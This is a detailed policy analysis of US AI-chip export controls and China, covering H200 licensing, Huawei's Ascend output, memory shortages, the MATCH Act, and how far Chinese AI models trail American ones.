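The timing of Nvidia's halt in shipments suggests some American causes. Huang, the loudest advocate of exports to China, had left as chief executive the week before. The Trump administration had moved to tighten other chip exports the previous day, and Nvidia was setting up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped, as Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,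 pointed out in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had a large unsold stock and little prospect of approval from Beijing, which gave it good commercial reasons to stop shipping.

Whatever its cause, the halt strengthens the Chinese argument against depending on American chips. A company that had planned its data centres around steady H200 deliveries would have lost its supplier during an earnings call, even though the H200 rule had not changed.

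### Orders for weaker chips

Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with US export rules. The combined list price was more than $35 billion, or roughly $11,700 per card. The total is about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales for the quarter.

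If Beijing lets these cards in, its policy will look quite different, because graphics cards usually suit inference better than training large models, and officials wanted to reserve inference for Chinese processors. Three million more Nvidia cards would also keep engineers at the three companies writing software for CUDA. China could then become about as dependent on Nvidia as supporters of H200 sales had hoped, but the cards need no licence and would not bring the US government a 25% share.

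Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s in 2025 but have received a small fraction of them, so orders alone don't show whether sales will happen. Beijing also blocked the RTX Pro 6000D, a similar card, in September 2025.

### Bargaining tactic or settled policy

Later events partly support McGuire's view that Beijing refused the H20 to get better chips. Washington offered the H200 within months, and Trump has since hinted at allowing sales of outdated Blackwells. Beijing has seen the offer improve twice, so it has good reason to keep refusing. Washington also stood to collect a tariff on H200 sales, so Beijing could expect American officials to care whether China let the chips in.

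Beijing's limits seem to be more than a bluff to get a better offer. The better offer has arrived, but Beijing has still admitted only a small number of H200s, even while Chinese AI companies have paid triple prices for the chips they could find. Its detailed rules also cover who may import, for what purpose and why a Chinese chip will not do. Officials who only wanted a better offer would have had little use for such rules, because they could have kept saying no.

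Self-reliance is therefore the better explanation of why imports stay low, but it doesn't explain every change in the policy. In January, Beijing went from blocking chips at customs to approving more than 400,000 within weeks, far too quickly for the change to reflect any progress at Huawei. Officials may have been bargaining, disagreeing among themselves or responding to pressure from the internet companies, and the public evidence doesn't show which. Beijing could also be firmly committed to self-reliance in the long term and still time approvals to get something in return.

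If Beijing has mainly been bargaining, it will probably accept a future offer of Blackwells in large numbers. If it wants self-reliance, it will probably allow in a limited number for training, ask buyers to justify each purchase and reduce the quota as Huawei's chips improve. Its decision on the three million graphics cards may be just as revealing and will probably come sooner, because the cards are already on order and Washington doesn't need to offer anything.

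## How far Chinese chipmakers can replace American chips

Beijing can keep turning H200s away only if Chinese factories can make enough good chips to replace them. The dispute in Washington also depends on whether they can. Jensen Huang expects Huawei to expand quickly, in which case a ban on Nvidia's chips would mostly give Huawei more customers. If McGuire is right that it can't, a ban would leave Chinese AI companies short of compute and help Huawei little, because it would have no more chips to sell.

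### Huawei's chips against the H200

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power that Chinese chip designers produce, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The 950PR, which went into volume production early in the year, suits the stage of inference in which a model processes a user's request. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has much faster memory, which suits it to training and to generating the answer.

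Both versions run at about 1,000 TFLOPS at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000, half that of the H200. Huawei's older 910C has a higher TPP of roughly 12,500, since Epoch AI's production figures imply that it runs at about 780 TFLOPS at 16 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | About $27,000 |
| Ascend 910C | About 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Above $16,400 |
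| Ascend 950PR | About 8,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | About 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | Above $37,000 |

The 950 is still an improvement for work that uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which it processes at 1,000 TFLOPS. The 910C cannot calculate directly in that format, so it runs the same work at 16 bits, at about 780 TFLOPS.

The 910C has nearly four-fifths of the H200's total processing performance (TPP), but Patel put it at between a third and a half. TPP measures a chip's peak speed, and immature software can keep a chip well below that peak. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

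Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while the system Huawei plans to ship with the 950 links 8,192. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's system, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to determine how well this works.

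Huawei's next Ascend chip may soon match the H200 on paper. In September, Huawei moved the launch of its 960DT from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, according to Inc. Russia. Huawei aims to double performance with each generation, which would give the 960DT a TPP of about 16,000, just above the H200's. McGuire forecast that no Huawei chip would beat the H200 before the end of 2027, so his forecast could prove wrong on this measure within months. His broader point would still hold, because Nvidia is also improving. Epoch AI expects the gap in peak speed between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by next year.

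### Manufacturing at SMIC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, makes most of the processors for the 950. It cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer and lets more small errors build up. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

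SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. A standard approximation for the share of working dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) is:

yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Because the area is in the exponent, large dies suffer much more than small ones. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone processors, at 137 square millimetres each, come out working. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate:

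- a 665 mm² die, the size of the two in each 910C, yields about 18%;
- a 400 mm² die, the size of the two in each 950, yields about 35%.

More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, so each wafer gives about 3.3 times as many working dies. This probably explains why Huawei accepted a lower TPP in its newer chip. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but Huawei has to rely mostly on SMIC for the 950.

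Poor yields make the chips expensive but don't seem to be what limits output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At a 35% yield, a wafer gives about 60 good dies for the 950. Huawei would need roughly 3,000 wafers a month, or 5% of SMIC's 2026 capacity, to make a million of these chips a year. Even at half that yield, SMIC would have room. Phone processors and other companies' AI chips compete for the same production lines, as Tom's Hardware points out, but Beijing would presumably want SMIC to put AI chips first.

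However, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip made at SMIC takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished package, while a comparable chip at TSMC takes about three, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei therefore cannot respond quickly to a change in American policy, since a chip it delivers in December 2026 has to start at SMIC around April.

Some Chinese designers have used foreign foundries instead, but since November 2026 a Chinese company has needed a US licence to have advanced chips made abroad, even if the foundry's own checks raise no concern. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC have halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences.

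### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds Chinese chipmakers back more than anything else. Before Washington restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in a few months, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and expects the company to use up its supply in 2026. Huawei also built up a reserve of processors by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. According to SemiAnalysis figures reported by The Decoder, those wafers yielded more than 2.9 million dies, enough for nearly 1.5 million 910C chips.

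Chinese-made memory is only starting to replace these stocks. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had about 5,000 wafers a month in HBM production at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT has made progress without extreme ultraviolet machines. In September it began mass production of its fifth generation of ordinary memory, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung “đòn chí mạng”*. HBM is harder to make because it requires stacking memory dies and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, citing the Korean trade press, reported in 2026 that CXMT was still testing HBM3, the kind the 950DT needs, and was unlikely to mass-produce it within the year.

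Huawei has partly designed around the problem. It describes the memory in both versions of the 950 as its own HBM, but Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something closer to the cheaper, slower memory found in phones. A photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM, and the low bandwidth is also consistent with phone-type memory.

Chip prices show how scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is. In September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* reports that the 950PR cost just over 80,000 yuan, up from about 60,000 early in the year. The two chips have the same processor, so most of the difference of about 170,000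 yuan ($25,000) seems to be the price of the 950DT's faster memory. Reuters' sources said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly get HBM through the grey market, often at several times what foreign buyers pay.

### Estimates of Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of Huawei's production. It worked out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, then divided by the amount each chip needs. The result is 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from about 800,000 in 2025:

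- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory, a figure taken from press reports of Huawei's plans;
- 430,000 910Cs with what remains of the foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025;
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM.

Together these chips have the processing power of about 880,000 H100s or H200s, which have equal TPP. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of about 23 million, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in the estimates.

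The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, more than it had planned earlier. Bloomberg's sources said in 2025 that Huawei would make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. At two dies per chip, that is enough for only 800,000 chips. IDC counted 572,000 chips shipped in the first half of the year. At that pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million over the full year, so it would need a much stronger second half to reach 1.5 million.

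Huawei's revenue forecast provides another check on the estimate. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. At the prices Reuters' sources gave for early 2026, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion. The forecast is consistent with those two parts of the estimate but would not cover any 950DTs, the least certain part. If CXMT's HBM3 is delayed until 2027, Huawei could lose most of the 240,000 chips that depend on Chinese memory, which would cut its total computing power by up to 14%.

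Estimates from early in the year were about half as high. Khawam wrote in March that nearly 900,000 H200s would be roughly twice what Chinese factories could produce in 2026, which implies about 450,000 H200-equivalents for the whole country. McGuire's figures imply about 400,000. The 950PR may explain much of the difference. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei drops to about 500,000, which is close to the earlier figures. An analyst who assumed that every serious AI chip needs HBM would have left the 950PR out.

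The output of other Chinese designers is harder to estimate. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but it announced that target before a memory shortage, so the figure is a weak forecast. Cambricon has raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20% to 30%. Two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, made similar increases. Baidu and Alibaba are also producing more of their own chips, and all of these companies compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

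### Licensed H200s against a year of Chinese output

Processing power gives a common scale for the chips Washington approved and the chips China makes. The approvals covered AMD's MI325X as well as the H200, as Goel, in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, notes, but treating them all as H200s gives a cautious total:

- approved by 11 May 2026: 879,868 × 15,832 = 13.9 billion TPP;
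- made by Huawei in 2026: (1,070,000 × 8,000) + (430,000 × 12,500) = 13.9 billion TPP.

The totals match by coincidence. If Huawei makes 80% of China's computing power, the country produces about 17.4 billion TPP a year, and Washington approved chips equivalent to 80% of that in just over five months. By McGuire's lower estimate of Chinese output, it approved more than twice a year's production.

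The approved chips would also bring in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the component China lacks most. If they were all H200s, they would contain about 124 million gigabytes of it. The 240,000 950DTs that depend on Chinese memory need about 23 million gigabytes, assuming Huawei uses a 96-gigabyte version this year, as Epoch AI expects. The US bars Samsung from selling advanced HBM to Huawei, but it was willing to license Nvidia chips that could contain more than five times as much HBM as those 950DTs need.

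Actual sales have been far smaller. Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to October amounted to an estimated 64,000 to 89,000 chips, or 6% to 8% of a year of Chinese output. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output by TPP, or more than all of it under Patel's lower assessment of Huawei's chips.

### Chipmaking equipment and the MATCH Act

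China's own chip output depends on machines that are mostly Dutch, Japanese and American. According to VietTimes, Chinese companies had imported 343 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines from ASML by early 2026, while Chinese factories could make only about five such machines a year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on such machines between 2024 and early 2026.

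A bill now before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would try to stop this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would bar sales of immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, to anywhere in China and restrict nearly all equipment, parts and technical support for five companies: SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, the memory maker YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. The sponsors named whole companies because a chipmaker can buy a machine for an older factory and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

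The Netherlands and Japan would first get a chance to adopt matching rules. The Senate bill gives them 150 days, with a possible extension of 90, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*. A version that Representative Michael Baumgartner offered for the House defence bill in June allows 240 days and one extension of 60. If the allies had not acted by the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to extend American jurisdiction to their machines. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) would let the department do this by covering machines with any controlled American content, or by restricting the American components inside them. The amendment also covers factories run by Chinese toolmakers, which would cut those toolmakers off from foreign parts for their own machines. It exempts existing foreign-owned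 plants in China and expires after five years.

ASML could then no longer sell immersion DUV machines to Chinese-owned factories. Tokyo Electron, which mainly makes machines that etch circuits and deposit thin layers of material, would need licences to supply the restricted plants, and officials would refuse them by default. Both companies would also need permission to service machines they have already sold. The original House bill required governments to refuse this permission, but the sponsors have since softened that requirement, and Eastland reports that companies will be able to apply.

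These machines need constant servicing, so ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate them and replace worn parts. Exposing each layer several times wears the machines out faster. Analysts at Bernstein thought the April version could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its present level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*.

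ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* is more doubtful. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, especially the lasers that supply a DUV machine's light, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. It is unclear whether either would have to stop deliveries. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might supply replacements.

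The act would probably limit China's memory production more than its processor production. If Ascends need only about 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity, SMIC could lose many machines and still make enough processors by cutting other work. CXMT has no such slack in HBM. It has to expand production more than threefold between 2026 and 2028 to meet the forecasts, which will take a lot of new equipment.

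ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but he may be right about some kinds of machine. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools nearly good enough for advanced chips, and a ban on Tokyo Electron's tools would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market. Chinese lithography is much further behind, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

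The plan also depends on the Dutch government, which is reluctant. Its trade minister rejected the softened terms on 4 December, and the government would consider how to resist the law if Congress passed it, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*.

Huawei also plans to stack two layers of processor on top of each other, which fits more transistors into a given area without finer lithography. Existing controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei does not plan to use stacking in an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser chips.

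### Whether controls have built up Chinese chipmakers

Chinese chipmakers have grown very quickly under the controls. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and the company may make three times as many in 2026. The timing only partly supports Huang's explanation that the growth came from Washington removing the competition.

China's effort to make its own chips began before the controls of October 2022. The government's main chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, when Chinese companies could buy almost any chip they wanted, and Huawei released CANN, its software for programming AI chips, in 2018. The fund raised another 204 billion yuan in 2019, the year Washington put Huawei on the Entity List, and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round was the largest and had the biggest increase over the previous one, which fits the view that American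 pressure made Beijing try harder. But the AI boom also began between the 2019 and 2024 rounds, and it would have made chips a more attractive investment anyway.

Washington's April 2025 ban on H20 sales should be a cleaner test. By IDC's count, Huawei's shipments nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Losing the H20 probably sent some buyers to Huawei, but from summer 2025, after Washington had allowed sales again, Beijing was also telling companies to avoid the chip. Cambricon's enormous growth in the first half of 2025 came too early for the ban to explain much of it. If its chips take about as long to make as Huawei's, the foundry had started making the ones sold in that period before the ban.

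Washington's decision in January 2026 to allow sales of a much better chip, the H200, would be the best test of whether American sales slow Huawei down, but Beijing let in so few that Huawei hardly had to compete with them. Huawei still expected its AI-chip revenue to grow by 60%. Because so few H200s arrived, that growth doesn't show what large sales would have done.

The parts inside Huawei's chips weaken Huang's case more than the dates do. Much of Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 came from processors made by TSMC and memory made by Samsung, which it bought before the rules took effect or obtained in spite of them. Controls may have created customers for the 910C, but foreign suppliers made much of what went into it. If Washington had enforced its rules on TSMC and restricted high-bandwidth memory earlier, Huawei would have had fewer chips to sell.

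A ban on Nvidia's chips helps Huawei by bringing it orders, money and engineers who have to learn its software, but limits on lithography equipment and high-bandwidth memory keep it from filling many of those orders. So far, the limits have had the stronger effect. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese memory alone, Huawei would produce only about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get at home that year, it would reach only about 11%.

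The outlook for 2030 is less favorable to the case for denying China American chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about new memory factories. That would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output that year, but 14 to 20 times what Huawei makes now and more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026. China could then replace American chips for most purposes, though it could not match the best of them.

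### What Huawei would lose if H200s arrived

While memory chips are scarce, Huawei can sell every Ascend it makes, so H200 imports would reduce its prices more than the number of chips it sells. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Inc. Russia. That is half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An H200 has twice the processing power of a 950DT and, at $27,000, costs about $10,000 less. If Chinese companies could import as many H200s as they wanted, Huawei would have to cut its price. To match the H200 on bandwidth per dollar, the 950DT's best feature, it would have to charge about $22,500 instead of $37,000. Across all 320,000 chips, that would reduce revenue by about $4.7 billion, a serious loss for a business that expected $12 billion.

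A small quota would do much less damage, because scarcity pushes up the price of imported chips too. At the $61,500 that Northwestern Polytechnical University paid, an H200 gives only about 20% more processing power per dollar than a 950DT, so Huawei would have little reason to offer a discount.

Huawei would also lose some of the feedback it needs to improve CANN. China's leading developers still train their models mainly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones mostly for inference. Every H200 that Beijing admits for training lets them delay switching to Chinese chips for that work.

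Beijing's import rules already prevent most of this harm. But they allow H200s for training, so Huawei gets less experience in the work where it is weakest and most needs demanding customers. Beijing seems to accept this because China's best AI developers would otherwise be short of chips.

Licensed sales are unlikely to hold Huawei back much before about 2028. For now, a shortage of memory keeps Huawei from making more chips than it can easily sell, so imports take little business from it. As the shortage eases, Huawei could start to lose orders to imports, but Beijing can tighten the import rules. The H200 will also be an old chip by then, so Washington would have to license a better one to have the same effect.

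## Whether chip shortages hold back Chinese AI

Export controls are meant to weaken Chinese AI by leaving Chinese companies with less compute. A company can be short of chips and still build a good model, so evidence of a shortage doesn't settle whether the controls have weakened Chinese AI. The evidence for a shortage is strong, but it is much harder to establish how much the shortage has weakened Chinese AI.

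### China's share of the world's compute

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average.

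China's share is even smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned roughly a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, which implies about 20 million worldwide and about 1 million owned by Chinese companies. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

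ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to include both and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a little over half of what Google owns. A companion ChinaTalk article started from the work Chinese AI systems do and independently reached almost the same number. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate took a minimum need of 558,000 H100-equivalents and multiplied it by five, assuming that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The article gives 10% to 30% as the plausible range, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million.

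China's compute is also less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What Chinese buyers pay

Sellers in China could not charge what they do for servers if the country had plenty of compute, as Huang told Patel it does. The mainland price of an eight-H200 server had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan, by late October. The price of a server with eight B300s, a Blackwell chip that Washington bars from China, has risen even faster. It went from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million ($1 million) by spring 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, reports a later price of more than 8 million yuan. Ferreira (2026),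 in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, or nearly 23 million yuan, by late November. That is five to six times the American price.

Worldwide demand explains little of the increase in the Chinese price, which rose by about 75% between late 2025 and spring 2026 while the American price rose by only about 10%, from $500,000 to $550,000. The difference came partly from a crackdown on smuggling and partly from booming demand inside China. Morgan Stanley found that usage of models from MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba rose as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March.

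The markup on a B300 somewhat exaggerates the general shortage, because part of it pays for the seller's legal risk. The buyer also gets no service or support from Nvidia. Whatever the reason for the price, a Chinese developer that needs another server can buy only a fifth or a sixth as much with the same money. Huawei has been raising its prices too, so the shortage extends beyond banned chips.

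### What Chinese developers say

In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then Alibaba's leading AI scientist, gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of leading the world in AI within five years. His forecast concerns only who will lead, so it is compatible with a very close race. It would have come true even if Chinese models were still just three months behind in 2031.

More recent accounts from inside two companies suggest that limits on overseas compute could delay their new models. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. If it loses that access completely, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person said capacity inside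 China could not make up the difference, and estimated that Kimi K4 might slip to about mid-2027. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. New US limits on overseas compute could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

These sources have less obvious reason to exaggerate than an executive speaking at a public summit, but they are anonymous, and their forecasts depend on how strictly Washington enforces the new rule.

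### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measures of the gap between Chinese and American AI are based on when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score on a set of tests. Many compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model, at 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

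The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October. The best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models. Other estimates use general ability. Epoch AI has a combined index, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, based on the length of tasks a model can complete half the time.

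| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months | September 2026 |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka | General | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

Chinese models may not be especially weak in cybersecurity. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to an American model from December 2025 overall, but to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. On those tests, its lag behind American models was two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall.

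It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI put the cyber gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it had narrowed by July. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on another widely used index, with models from several American companies in between. Some of that difference came from a change in the tests.

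### What the scores leave out

These comparisons cover only released models. American developers often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, which puts the American lead at about nine months.

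Release dates also distort the figures. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor Fable 5.1 had changed. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until the next release. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's best American score. The forward-looking gap is closer to what Washington wants to know, but estimating it requires forecasting both compute and the pace of research.

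The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests, because developers can tune a model for well-known public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

Test scores measure what one copy of a model can do and omit the capacity to serve users, which is their most important omission for chip controls. Running a model for millions of people takes far more chips than running one copy. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, so it would take 12 H200s just to hold one copy in memory, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 chips. Two countries could have equally good models, but one could run many times more copies, which matters for revenue and for the large-scale cyberattacks that worried Patel.

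### Why a large shortage can produce a small gap

American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an Institute for Progress estimate described by ChinaTalk. The institute calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of only about 13 months, so a gap of a few months does not prove that compute hardly matters.

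The lead is so short because the amount of compute behind the best models grows very fast. A simple formula reproduces the institute's figure:

lead in months = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(G)

R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. G is the yearly growth factor of effective compute, which counts both extra chips and better methods of using them. If R is 16, a 13-month lead requires a G of about 13. McGuire estimates that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, which would leave about a threefold yearly gain from better methods. The formula assumes that Chinese developers know the same methods as American developers and divide their compute in the same way.

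| American compute as a multiple of Chinese | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months |
| 8 | 9.7 months |
| 4 | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 3.2 months |

Each doubling of Chinese compute shortens the US lead by about 3.2 months. The 879,868 chips that BIS had approved by May would add about 31% to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If AI developers got their usual share of them, the lead would shrink by about 1.3 months. That is noticeable when the measured gap is three to seven months, but much smaller than you might expect from the number of chips.

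The formula also gives a rough estimate of what the controls achieve. If Chinese developers would otherwise have a quarter of American compute instead of a sixteenth, the controls have doubled the lead that comes from compute. Nobody knows what the ratio would be without the controls, because other factors, such as revenue, also limit Chinese purchases. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. If they could afford only an eighth of American compute in an open market, the controls would account for just 3.2 months of the lead.

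### Learning from American models

A 13-month compute lead is still about twice the gap that Epoch AI observes, so something must be helping Chinese developers catch up. The Institute for Progress attributes about 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

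Distillation lets a developer skip the most compute-intensive part of the search for successful answers. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024. In this kind of training, a model attempts a hard problem repeatedly, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. A Chinese developer can collect the successful answers without using compute on the failed attempts. In one published case, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

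The estimate of 6.5 months rests on little evidence, mainly experiments such as DeepSeek's. Several specialists also think copying gets too much emphasis. Toner (2026) told senators that distillation clearly helps, but that other factors, legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much. Chan told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), match models three or four times its size.

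Efficient methods are part of the explanation, but they probably don't give China a lasting advantage. ChinaTalk reports that Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason why laboratories with fewer chips should discover better methods faster than those with more. American developers can also read Chinese papers and use the same methods with 16 times as much compute.

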